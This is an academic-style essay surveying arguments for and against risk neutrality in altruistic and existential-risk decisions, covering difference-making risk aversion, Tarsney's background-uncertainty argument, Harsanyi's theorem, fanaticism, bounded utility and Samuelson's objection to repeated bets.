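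A start-up's success depends on both kinds of luck. A founder usually can't sell most of her company, because buyers would suspect her of knowing something bad about it or of planning to work less. Ordinary founders therefore demand extra expected profit for having so much of their wealth in one firm, and a small altruistic founder can earn this extra profit without minding the risk specific to her firm. But start-ups also rise and fall with the stock market, so if many supporters of a cause start companies, the others have a reason to hold safer assets than they otherwise would.

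The importance of the covariance depends on how much more good a pound does in bad times, and there are few good estimates of this. Tomasik doubts that the effect is large. He thinks the value of an extra dollar falls much more slowly for a charity as it gets richer than for an individual, so altruists should still be much closer to risk neutral than most investors. Donors to the global poor can also argue that they will always find another household to help, whose needs depend little on share prices in rich countries. But in a slump, other donors and governments may give less, and the poor may earn less. An estimate of how quickly returns fall when one funder spends more, with everything else unchanged, omits these effects. The covariance is a sound objection to complete risk neutrality, but it hardly shows that donors should be as cautious as someone saving for her own retirement.

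### Caution about one's own contribution

Many donors are also cautious because they want to be confident that they themselves will achieve something. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues call this difference-making risk aversion in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022). In one of their examples, Mustafa has $1000 to give and is choosing between a charity that distributes bednets against malaria and one that treats children for worms. He thinks bednets are slightly better in expectation, and that each programme has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. If he splits the money, the chance that his gift achieves nothing may fall to 25%.

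Splitting Mustafa's $1000 between the two charities has almost no effect on how much the total good might vary, because many others give to both. The world is hardly worse off if his gift achieves nothing, so by splitting it he gives up some expected good to reduce a risk that matters only to him. An investor has a stronger reason to diversify, because a bad year for her portfolio makes her poor.

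Greaves and colleagues argue that such preferences can't be purely benevolent, because a benevolent person wants the world to be better, no matter who improves it. Their argument relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach some level. In their case *Swap and sweeten*, the outcome of each option depends on a fair coin toss. With a bonus of 5 for option B, the goodness of the world is as follows.

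| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 25 |

A fair coin decides the outcomes of A and B. A has an equal chance of yielding 10 or 20, and B has an equal chance of yielding 10 or 25, so B stochastically dominates A. But A improves on doing nothing by 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while B improves on it by nothing on heads and by 25 on tails. If a person's utility is the square root of the difference she makes, her expected utility is 3.16 from A and 2.5 from B, so she chooses A even though B offers the world better prospects.

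Two people with such preferences can also do worse together than necessary. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, and a risky one, which saves four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both men choose them, exactly one succeeds. If each man is averse to risk in his own contribution and the harm is small enough, both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and cause the harm twice, although the two risky projects would have saved four lives for certain without the harm.

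A person who maximises the expected difference she makes avoids both problems. The outcome if she did nothing is the same for all her options, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking by expected value. Greaves and colleagues conclude that a donor can't justify caution about her own contribution by her concern for how well the world goes. They don't claim that such caution is always wrong, since morality may include more than benevolence.

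### Adding a little good and changing the odds

Another way for a small actor to matter is to change the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that the world stays at S with probability 1 − q and falls to C with probability q, and that she can lower q by a small amount δ. Expected utility then rises by

δ × [u(S) − u(C)].

Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so she is exactly risk neutral about δ. She values a certain reduction in risk of one in a million as much as a 50% chance of a reduction of two in a million. But the size of the gain depends on the whole drop in utility from S to C, not on the slope at S.

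The table uses the utility functions from the previous section, scaled to have slope 1 at S. It shows the certain increase in the value of the status quo, in millionths of a unit, that would do as much good as removing a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. In the middle column the world stays at S if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and in the last it reaches G. For the logarithm, C is worth 0.01 instead of 0.

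| Utility function | Catastrophe replaced by S | Catastrophe replaced by G |
|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 10 |
| √v | 2 | 6.3 |
| v/(v + 1) | 2 | 3.6 |
| log v | 4.6 | 6.9 |

Four donors who agree about small projects near S would thus disagree about how many of those projects to give up for a slightly lower risk of extinction. Aversion to risk in the total makes prevention more valuable in the middle column and less valuable in the last. Greaves and colleagues likewise remark that this aversion may well strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes but can also weaken it.

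Donors are therefore mistaken if they refuse, out of risk aversion, to fund prevention merely because their own gift will almost certainly make no difference. In another of their examples, Evie has $1000 and thinks it has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing human extinction. If she prefers a health charity because she will probably achieve something, she is averse to risk in the difference she makes. If she were averse to risk in how the world turns out, she might have reason to fund extinction prevention instead.

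The distinction matters for anyone who plays a small part in the launch choice. Suppose an engineer's work raises the probability of a launch by δ. It changes expected utility by

δ × [EU(launch) − u(S)].

However small δ is, it can't change the sign of the bracket, so her break-even risk is the same as that of someone who decides alone. The small-share argument for risk neutrality doesn't apply to her, even if she is one of thousands, because it concerns people who add a small x to the total, while she adds a small δ to the probability of a very large change.

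### Uncertainty about everything else

Another argument, however, takes cautious people close to the 90% figure without assuming that utility is proportional to value. It starts from the fact that nobody knows how much value the world contains apart from the results of their own choice. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, considers a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or to cause one death. Taken alone, the gamble doesn't stochastically dominate doing nothing, because it makes a result below zero more likely. But it can dominate once both options include an unknown amount of background value.

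Let t be any level that the total might reach. The gamble raises the total to t or higher if it succeeds and the background is at most two units below t. It lowers the total below t if it fails and the background is less than one unit above t. Success and failure are equally likely, and the first range is twice as wide as the second. So if the probability density of the background never varies by more than a factor of two within any three units, the gamble improves the chance of reaching t. This holds for every t, so the gamble dominates.

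Tarsney's result requires several conditions:

- The background must be probabilistically independent of what the person chooses and of how her choice turns out.
- Total value must be the sum of the background and the result of her choice.
- The density of the background must not fall off faster than exponentially in its tails. A normal distribution fails this test, because far down its lower tail the density just above t is many times the density just below.
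- The background must be spread widely in comparison with the stakes.

When they hold, they leave little room for risk aversion about ordinary gambles. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of its central estimate, with exponential tails. An option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if p is above 25%, and Tarsney calculates that it dominates doing nothing if p is above 25.2%. If the option could save 2000 lives instead of two, its expected value is positive above 0.025%, but dominance requires 0.3%, twelve times as much. Someone who rejects only dominated options must therefore be almost risk neutral about moderate chances, but may refuse bets that depend on a tiny probability of an enormous gain.

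Economists found the same effect independently. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved that if one gamble has a higher mean than another, some independent background risk makes the first dominate the second. A single background risk can do this for any finite list of gambles with different means, provided that none has very heavy tails. For a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10, they constructed such a background with a standard deviation of $3,525. It is 99% normal, but the remaining 1% has heavy tails, which are necessary for the proof. The theorem does not show that any large background risk would work.

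These results are powerful because nearly all people who disagree about risk accept stochastic dominance. Tarsney notes that rank-dependent and risk-weighted rules satisfy it, as expected utility does. We can apply his method to the launch choice by giving the background exponential tails on both sides and measuring its average distance from the centre in units of S. Launching then dominates the status quo at any risk up to 37% if that distance is 1, up to 85% if it is 10, and up to 89.5% if it is 100.

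Exponential utility functions help explain where these figures come from. Suppose a person's utility is −e^(−av), where a larger a means more caution. An independent background multiplies the expected utility of all her options by the same factor, so it can't change her ranking as long as the factor is finite. With an average distance of 1, the factor is finite only if a is below 1, and everyone in this family with a below 1 already had a break-even risk above 37%. The background doesn't make any of them bolder, and it gives people with a of 1 or more an expected utility of minus infinity whatever they do. They may reply that this result depends on the far tail of the distribution, the part for which we have the least evidence. Tarsney answers that if someone gives any credence to a distribution with such tails, her overall distribution will have them too.

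Tarsney looks for enough independent value in the rest of the universe. The total welfare there depends on the number of galaxies, the number of populations of beings that matter morally, how long each population lasts and how well its members live. Astronomers know of no upper limit to the size of a finite universe, and one prior that cosmologists have proposed gives its volume a very heavy tail. Tarsney suggests a billion lives as a conservative scale for the uncertainty. On that scale, a chance of less than about one in a billion of an astronomical benefit would not dominate saving one life for certain. He largely leaves open what happens if the universe is infinite.

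The independence condition is harder to meet than the size condition. Much of our uncertainty about distant populations is about what makes any life valuable, such as whether larger brains count for more or whether typical lives are worth living. The answers would change the value of C, S and G as well as the value of the background, so this part of the uncertainty isn't independent. The uncertainty that remains once we settle on one set of answers may be much smaller.

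The launch choice also requires much wider background uncertainty. For a donor who might save two lives, uncertainty about a few hundred other lives is enough. For someone who might end humanity, the uncertainty must span many times the value of everything humanity now has, and it must concern things the catastrophe would not affect. A person who cares only about humanity's future has almost no such uncertainty, because the launch puts nearly all of that future at stake.

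## Whether utility should be linear in value at every scale

The arguments from calculus and from background uncertainty apply only when the stakes are small compared with something else, so neither settles a choice that risks humanity's entire future. Other arguments for risk neutrality don't have this limit. They start from how value adds up across people, from what is good for each person, and from the idea that people whom a choice cannot affect should not influence it. If one of them succeeds, utility is linear in value from C to G, and the 90% figure still holds.

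### Adding up lives

It takes two steps to get from "saving 2000 people is twice as good as saving 1000" to "a 50% chance of saving 2000 is as good as saving 1000 for certain." *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson 2026) states these steps as separate claims. Additivity holds that one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when the values of the individual lives in it add up to at least as much. Expected value theory holds that the best gamble is the one with the highest expected value.

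Additivity compares outcomes, not gambles, and it only puts them in order. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a family of views that accept this order without being risk neutral about total wellbeing. On these views, the value of an outcome is

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

where v₁ to vₙ are the wellbeing of individual people, and f always rises but never passes some upper limit. Someone who holds such a view prefers a larger total to a smaller one, just as a total utilitarian does. But if she maximises the expectation of V, she may refuse a coin toss that would either triple the total or reduce it to zero.

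Even if saving 2000 lives is twice as good as saving 1000, a person's utility for it need not be twice as high, and the square-root maximiser's isn't. To rule her out, we need the further premise that the best gamble is the one with the highest expected good. The philosopher John Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis. Together with a scale on which 2000 lives count twice as much as 1000, it makes utility linear in the number of lives saved.

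One defence of the hypothesis makes it true by definition. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that some authors think the question of how much better one outcome is than another is ambiguous at best, and let expected value theory settle what it means. "G is ten times as good as S, counting from C" then just means that a one-in-ten chance of G, with C otherwise, is as good as S. This defence can't support the 90% figure, because we would have to know which risks are worth taking for G before we could assign it the value 10. It also makes additivity harder to establish, because if the scale is built from choices between gambles, someone has to show that 2000 lives come out at twice the value of 1000.

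Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, looks for a better justification by connecting different contexts in which we evaluate things. If we must use the same scale of good to weigh people against one another and to weigh risks, we have less freedom to change its shape. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi makes that connection precise.

### What is good for each person

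Harsanyi published the theorem in 1955. In terms of what is good for people, its premises are these:

- For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for her satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies the axioms too.
- If two gambles are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall. Broome calls this the Principle of Personal Good.

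Broome defends the first two premises in his chapter *The Coherence of Good* (1991). Together, the three imply that overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If it also makes no difference who is who, the weights are equal.

A case with two people shows where the linearity comes from. Ann and Bob are in danger, and a fair coin decides who lives.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
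| Shared fate | Both live | Both die |
| Split fate | Only Ann lives | Only Bob lives |

Under one arrangement, a fair coin decides whether Ann and Bob both live or both die. Under the other, it decides which one of them lives. Each has an even chance of living either way, so the arrangements are equally good for each of them, and therefore equally good overall. If u(k) is the overall utility when k people live, then ½u(2) + ½u(0) = u(1), so the second life adds exactly as much utility as the first.

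The same reasoning works for N people. We can pick k of them at random to live, or let all N live with probability k/N and none otherwise. Each person's chance is k/N either way, so

u(k) = (k/N) × u(N) + (1 − k/N) × u(0).

If utility is linear in the number of survivors, from nobody to everybody, then in a population of eight billion, the certain survival of 800 million people chosen at random is exactly as good as a 10% chance that everyone survives and a 90% chance that nobody does.

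Many people will think the 10% chance is worse, because it probably ends with no one left. They have to reject a premise, most likely the Principle of Personal Good, since they prefer an arrangement that is no better for any of the eight billion. They could say that science, languages and institutions matter apart from what they do for anyone. They could also say that future generations lose their chance to exist, but then they are no longer talking about a fixed population.

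The theorem makes utility linear in the number of people who receive a given good, but not in how much each person receives. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. A guaranteed welfare of 4 is then as good for someone as a coin toss between 1 and 9. If we add up these utilities, a society where two people have 4 each is as good as one where they have 1 and 9, although the equal society has less total welfare. Broome calls this link between attitudes to risk and attitudes to inequality remarkable, and says it was Harsanyi's original purpose.

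Suppose that C, S and G would give everyone a welfare of 0, 1 and 10 respectively. If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, the break-even risk is 68% for each person and for society. Under the theorem, society should be as cautious as is right within a single life. Reaching 90% requires first applying Bernoulli's hypothesis to each person's own welfare, which is why the economist Amartya Sen doubted that Harsanyi had derived utilitarianism. *Utilitarianism and expected utility* (Broome, 1987) also examines how far the theorem supports its apparently utilitarian conclusion.

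Broome notes that Harsanyi's proof also assumes that probabilities are objective and known to everyone. People disagree about p in the launch choice, which weakens the Principle of Personal Good. Half the population might favour a launch because they expect it to enrich them at the other half's expense, while the other half expect the reverse. Everyone would then think the launch is good for herself, but they can't all be right.

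A more serious limit is that the launch affects who will ever live. C would prevent all later generations, and G might bring trillions of people into existence. The Principle of Personal Good compares how good two gambles are for the same person, and it is unclear whether a gamble can be worse for someone because she never exists. We could extend the principle by treating non-existence as a possible outcome for each possible person. If there are ten billion possible people, each has a 10% chance of existing whether we create a random billion of them for certain or take a 10% chance of creating them all. Under the extended principle, the two options would be equally good, and utility would be linear in the number of people who ever live. But someone who prefers the certain billion can reply that her preference overrides nobody's interests, because people who never exist have no interests.

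### People whom the choice cannot affect

The choice between funding bednets and funding medical research surely does not depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* uses an updated version of this argument, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, an online digest of the paper, gives the condition behind the argument, Background Independence: if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same outcome to both.

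For an expected-utility maximiser this condition leaves very few options. Let x be the number of good lives that depend on her choice and b the number elsewhere. Her ranking of gambles over x must be the same whatever b is. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and unit, so

u(x + b) = α(b) × u(x) + β(b),

where α(b) is positive. If u is smooth, we can take the first and second derivatives with respect to x. Both are multiplied by α(b), which cancels when we divide one by the other. The Arrow–Pratt measure A is therefore the same at x + b as at x, and since b can be anything, it is the same everywhere. If A is zero, utility is a straight line. If A is a positive constant a, utility is −e^(−ax), up to zero point and unit. A negative constant gives a risk-seeking exponential.

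The cautious exponential is much more risk averse when the stakes are large than when they are small. Suppose someone finds saving one million people for certain as good as a coin toss between saving three million and saving none. This fixes a at about 0.48 per million lives. She must then prefer saving one million for certain to a 38% chance of saving all eight billion people alive. If only a hundred lives are at stake, she is almost exactly risk neutral. A much smaller a avoids the absurd choice about billions, but makes her almost risk neutral about millions too.

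Background Independence therefore leaves the launch choice open, though only within this one family. The larger a is, the further the break-even risk falls below 90%. Anyone who picks one of these curves has to explain why caution should set in at a particular number of lives, whereas a straight line involves no such number.

The condition is less obvious for extinction than for charity. Some people think human extinction would be a greater loss if there were no other intelligent life in the universe. They deliberately let distant facts influence their choice, so the Egyptian example will not persuade them.

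### Fanaticism

If utility is linear and there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, any chance of success, however small, is worth taking if the payoff is large enough. Wilkinson illustrates this with a donor who has $2,000. She can give it to a malaria charity and certainly save one life, or she can fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of allowing blissful lives to continue without end. Expected value theory favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10^100. Wilkinson calls the general claim fanaticism, which holds that for any probability above zero and any certain value, some finite value is so great that having that probability of it is better.

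If G in the launch choice has value V instead of 10, the risk-neutral break-even risk is 1 − 1/V, which is 99.9% when V is 1000 and approaches 100% as V grows. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a common-sense utopia in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily without war, environmental destruction or much suffering. According to the paper's common-sense intuitions, no future could be good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. Someone with linear utility has to accept the gamble if the prize is more than a thousand times as good as the utopia. A square-root maximiser also has to accept it if the prize is more than a million times as good. Both accept because their utility has no upper limit, so the conflict with the intuition is not specific to linear utility.

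A rule that ignores very small probabilities would not help in this case, since a 0.1% chance of success is not very small. Such rules also behave oddly around the threshold below which they ignore probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas consider a version that uses the extreme tails of a distribution only to break ties. It implies that creating one life can be at least as good as creating 10^80 lives, if the chance of creating the one life is just above the threshold and the chance of creating the others is a trillionth of a percent below it.

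### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism is hard to avoid, even though it is hard to believe. A dying woman has a ticket that is good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and each further trade also multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of a percent. She dies that night after 50,000 trades, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below one in 10^21.

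Each trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Any theory of gambles must therefore be reckless, be timid, or deny that betterness is transitive. A reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, endorses the whole sequence. A timid theory implies that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny decrease in its probability. Denying transitivity allows cyclical preferences, which make anyone who holds them vulnerable to money pumps.

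Recklessness conflicts with principles that seem beyond dispute. The St Petersburg gamble illustrates this. It pays 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on, so every possible payoff is finite but the expected value is infinite. Suppose a risk-neutral person holds one such gamble and can swap it for another, independent one. Whatever the first turns out to pay, she would prefer the unresolved second gamble to that payment. Yet before either is resolved, neither is better. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected utility, produces gambles of this kind unless it gives up the even weaker principle that an option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well whatever happens.

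Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity. If a large enough finite payoff makes a tiny chance worth taking, so does an infinite one. A reckless person therefore prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any certain finite good.

Timidity has problems too. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a device that saves 1000 lives. An engineer redesigns the device so that it saves 10,000 lives but fails one time in a hundred, in which case it saves only 999. The new device is surely better. Each further redesign multiplies the number saved by ten but saves one life fewer if the device fails. After a thousand steps the device saves 10^1003 lives, or none if it fails, and the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%. A timid theory can imply that the final device is no better than the first. If it does, it also implies that at least one redesign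 was not an improvement, or that "better than" is not transitive.

Wilkinson argues that such consequences make fanaticism the more plausible view. He adds that people who reject it must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently at different scales or become absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices will also depend on their beliefs about what happened in ancient Egypt, and they will often prefer one option while knowing that they would prefer the other if they learned more. Wilkinson's later paper *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the argument about ancient Egypt against objections by Russell and Goodsell.

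He answers people who find fanaticism incredible by arguing that our intuitions about probability are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. This evidence weakens the intuition against fanaticism, but it also weakens the case for fanaticism, because we rely on intuition when we judge that, even beyond 10^1000 years, ten times as many years are worth a 0.1% lower chance of getting them.

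In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the demand for a consistent theory. He argues that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that we can sometimes violate it without being irrational. If so, someone who launches at a risk of 89% can't defend her choice by citing the theory, because that choice may itself involve huge values.

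### Gambles without an expected value

With unlimited utility, some gambles have no expected value at all, not even an infinite one. The Pasadena game pays 2 with probability ½, −2 with probability ¼, 8/3 with probability ⅛, and in general (−1)^(n−1) × 2ⁿ/n with probability 1/2ⁿ. If we multiply each payoff by its probability, we get the series

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

Added in this order, the terms sum to about 0.69. If we instead take two negative terms after every positive one, they sum to about 0.35, and we can reach any total by choosing a suitable order. Nothing about the game makes one order the right one. Wilkinson concludes that expected value theory can't compare the game with any other option, or even with itself.

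Wilkinson argues that the value of humanity's future may also lack an expected value. A simple reason is that someone might one day play a Pasadena game for moral stakes, and any chance of that, however small, would leave the whole prospect without an expected value. But Wilkinson doubts this simple argument, since we may know that nobody will ever play such a game. He adds that even if we should not rule out any outcome, we might still rule out some probability distributions over outcomes.

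His main argument starts from a point in the distant future beyond which our evidence supports no particular predictions. He models the value after that point as a sum over isolated clusters of life that reproduce. It would be overconfident to assign zero probability to life surviving until then, and he argues that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution whose expected value is undefined. If so, and if value is additive and counts equally whenever it occurs, expected value theory alone never ranks one real option above another.

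We calculated the 90% figure by putting a single number on G, but G is itself a spread of possible futures. If that spread has no expected value, 10(1 − p) is undefined for any p below 1, and we can't calculate the 90% figure. G doesn't cancel out of the comparison, even though both options can lead to it, because the launch changes its probability.

A suitable form of risk sensitivity would restore definite comparisons. Wilkinson sees this as a possible argument for risk sensitivity in ethics, but he prefers to keep risk neutrality and strengthen expected value theory. Many of the extensions others have proposed can't rank the futures he describes, but he presents a stronger one that may be able to. Risk neutrality about total value may therefore be defensible, but it needs a stronger principle than averaging, and accepting ordinary expected value theory doesn't yet commit anyone to that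 principle.

### Bounded utility

If utility has both an upper and a lower limit, every gamble has a finite expected utility, the devil's trades eventually stop being attractive, and no tiny chance can outweigh everything else.

A bounded utility function makes a person nearly indifferent between some outcomes that differ enormously in value. Suppose that a person with the utility function v/(v + 1), which never reaches 1, already has a value of 1000. Her utility is about 0.999, so she would refuse a 0.1% risk of C no matter how large the possible gain. If she had a value of a million, she would consider losing 99.9% of it about as bad as a 0.1% risk of losing all of it. Neither attitude is easy to defend if the value consists of people's lives.

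She also violates Background Independence. Suppose the universe contains some value, measured in units of S, that the launch can't affect, and that utility depends on the total. Her break-even risk is then as follows.

| Value elsewhere | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 100 | 89.1% |
| 1000 | 89.9% |

If distant galaxies are full of happy beings, a person with bounded utility will accept almost the same gambles with humanity's future as a risk-neutral person. *Beyond Existential Risk* explains that humanity is then a small part of the total, so her utility is nearly linear over the range that humanity's future can affect. She can avoid this by applying the bound only to humanity's own future, but then she values lives here differently from lives elsewhere.

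Bounded utility can still favor strange long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians record a long and happy past but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy was real. If the records are accurate, total utility is already so near its limit that further benefits add almost nothing. The second policy can therefore have the higher expected utility, although it will almost certainly do nothing.

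A lower limit on value is less plausible than an upper one. Making a wonderful society ten times larger may not seem to make it ten times better, but making a society of beings in constant agony ten times larger does seem to make it many times worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore rejects a lower limit. But if value has only an upper limit, the possibility of misery dominates calculations of expected value. The paper estimates that humanity or its successors could reach about 10^22 star systems. If a happy solar system already comes close to the upper limit, while misery can grow in proportion to the resources devoted to it, then a chance of about one in 10^22 of the worst future is enough to make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

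### Utility without a floor

This mirror image of fanaticism also appears in climate economics, in a different form. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published what he called a dismal theorem, which concerns how much consumption a society should give up now to guarantee one extra unit in the future. He used CRRA utility, a family of functions whose curvature depends on a single number γ. If future consumption is c, an extra unit then is worth c^(−γ), so the answer depends on the average of c^(−γ) over all the values c might take.

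Suppose that the logarithm of c has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average is then

e^(−γμ + γ²σ²/2),

which is finite. But nobody knows σ. The society has to estimate it from a limited record, which never completely rules out very large values. As σ grows, its probability declines only like a power of σ, while the exponential above grows much faster. Averaged over all possible values of σ, the result is infinite, so the society should give up almost everything now for one guaranteed unit later. If γ is above 1, utility itself has no floor, and by the same arithmetic the expected utility of the future is minus infinity.

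Weitzman put a limit on how bad the future could be and showed that the society's willingness to pay grows without bound as that limit is loosened. He did not recommend infinite sacrifice. With a limit in place, the society's policy depends mostly on a guess about the worst case, which ordinary data do little to inform.

William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The distribution must have a fat tail, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought such preferences would commit a society to enormous sacrifices to avoid extremely improbable disasters. For example, with γ = 2, utility is −1/c, and someone with a consumption of 1 and a one-in-a-billion chance of falling to a trillionth of that would give up 99.9% of her consumption to remove the risk.

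Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity, but someone still has to choose a finite floor. The log maximiser, who accepts a risk of up to a third if C is worth 0.01, accepts only 20% if it is worth 0.0001. For anyone with a utility function of this kind, the caution that appears to come from her attitude to risk comes mostly from her judgement of how bad extinction is.

### Whether futures are nearly all-or-nothing

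The shape of the utility function would matter much less if the future could turn out in only two ways. Suppose every possible long-run future has a value of either about 0 or about 10. The status quo is then a gamble that eventually ends at 10 with some probability q, rather than a third value between them. For every utility function that rises with value, launching is better if 1 − p is greater than q. If humanity has a 60% chance of reaching the good future without the launch, the risk-neutral person, the square-root maximiser and the person with bounded utility should all launch if the risk is below 40%, and not if it is above.

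*Beyond Existential Risk* calls a picture of this kind Dichotomy. In it, possible futures cluster either near zero value or at some high value, and nothing we do can move them in between. The paper uses Dichotomy to test Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If Dichotomy is true, people who follow Maxipok lose little by ignoring everything else.

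The paper considers three defences of Dichotomy and finds none of them adequate. The first is that any reasonably good civilisation may drift towards the best one. But a dictator who can't be removed might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. The second is that value may have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would approach. That limit would have to be low enough for most futures to come close to it, yet high enough that the present world does not, and it would not make the bad futures similar in value. The third is that the best use of resources may be so much better than all the others that only futures devoted to it count. The paper takes no position on this, but observes that different groups might divide the resources of space between them. If only some groups put their share to the best use, the total value could lie anywhere between the extremes.

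Uncertainty about the shape of the distribution also counts against Dichotomy. If someone gives some credence to a two-peaked distribution and some to a spread-out one, their overall distribution is spread out, unless the stakes are much higher if Dichotomy is true.

Without Dichotomy, an action can change the value of a future in which humanity survives as well as the probability that it does. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value if humanity avoids it, with a subscript b for doing nothing in particular and x for the action. The paper divides the gain in expected value into two parts:

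(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

In one example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%. If surviving without the government is worth 10 and extinction is worth 0, eliminating the risk adds 0.1 to expected value and the permanent loss subtracts 0.5. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice because only the reduction in risk counts. A risk-neutral person would reject it because expected value is 9.5 with the government and 9.9 without it.

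A person with utility v/(v + 1) agrees with Maxipok, because her expected utility is 0.905 with the government and 0.900 without it. Her utility is so close to its upper limit of 1 that losing a twentieth of all future value lowers it less than a 1% risk of losing everything does.

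## Repeated gambles and the risk of ruin

A casino can ignore the result of any single roulette spin, because its average profit over a million spins will almost certainly be close to the expected profit. Many people defend maximizing expected value in the same way, arguing that someone who does so in every choice will do best in the long run. Suppose a coin toss wins $200 or loses $100. The expected gain is $50 and the standard deviation is $150. Over 100 independent tosses, the expected gain grows a hundredfold to $5,000, while the standard deviation grows only tenfold to $1,500 because good and bad luck partly cancel. The chance of losing money overall is about one in 2,300.

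This argument needs four conditions:

- There are many choices, and no single one has stakes that dwarf the rest.
- Their results are largely independent of one another.
- Gains and losses add up, instead of multiplying what the person already has.
- No loss can end the series.

A hospital board that approves hundreds of small programmes may come close to meeting the conditions of the long-run argument. The launch choice doesn't meet them, because it comes once, its stakes are far larger than those of other decisions, and no later success can make up for C. The long-run argument therefore doesn't support the 90% figure.

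### Samuelson's objection

Even for a series of small bets, repetition is a weaker reason to maximise expected value than it seems. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson recalls offering the $200/$100 coin toss to some colleagues. One refused because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would gladly take 100 such bets. Samuelson thought this was a mistake. A hundred tosses make a loss unlikely, but they also raise the largest possible loss to $10,000, and an expected-utility maximiser has to consider the size of that loss as well as its probability.

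Samuelson proved that a person must refuse a series of bets if she would refuse a single one at every level of wealth the series could take her to. Suppose the series is 100 tosses and she has played 99. Whatever her wealth is by then, she would rather skip the last toss, so 99 tosses are better for her than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

The colleague's answer is irrational only if he meets that condition, and he may not. For example, someone with log utility refuses this bet only if her wealth is below $200. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series may be worth taking if the single bet becomes acceptable at higher levels of wealth. This can happen when utility has a kink at present wealth. If each dollar below that point counts four times as much as each dollar above it, one toss is worth −$100 in utility and two tosses are worth −$50,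 but three are worth +$37.50. Like Samuelson's colleague, this person refuses one toss but accepts a hundred. *Adding Risks* (Ross 1999) likewise argues that expected-utility maximisers can consistently accept long series of good bets.

Whether a series is worth taking thus depends on the shape of the utility function. Repetition doesn't change that shape, and it doesn't by itself turn a bad bet into a good one. A person whose utility is linear in money already accepts a single toss, without appealing to the long run.

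Samuelson found some truth in the saying that there is safety in numbers. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss. But if it also doubles the number of its owners, each owner's largest loss stays the same and each owner's gain becomes more certain. Dividing the risk among more people reduces it. The colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Together they have the same expected gain as the single large bet, $50, but a standard deviation of $15 instead of $150. Humanity can't divide the risk of the launch choice, because nobody outside humanity can take a share.

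### Single choices that will probably fail

Some defences of risky choices don't rely on repetition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On expected utility, part 2*, compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second option saves ten lives in expectation but will almost certainly save nobody. He offers three arguments for choosing it.

One argument breaks the small chance into a chain of larger ones. Suppose someone thinks that an even chance of saving twice as many people, and otherwise nobody, is as good as saving a given number for certain. For her, saving one person for certain is as good as an even chance of saving two, and saving two for certain is as good as an even chance of saving four. If she chains seven such gambles, saving one person for certain is as good as a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is clearly better than that.

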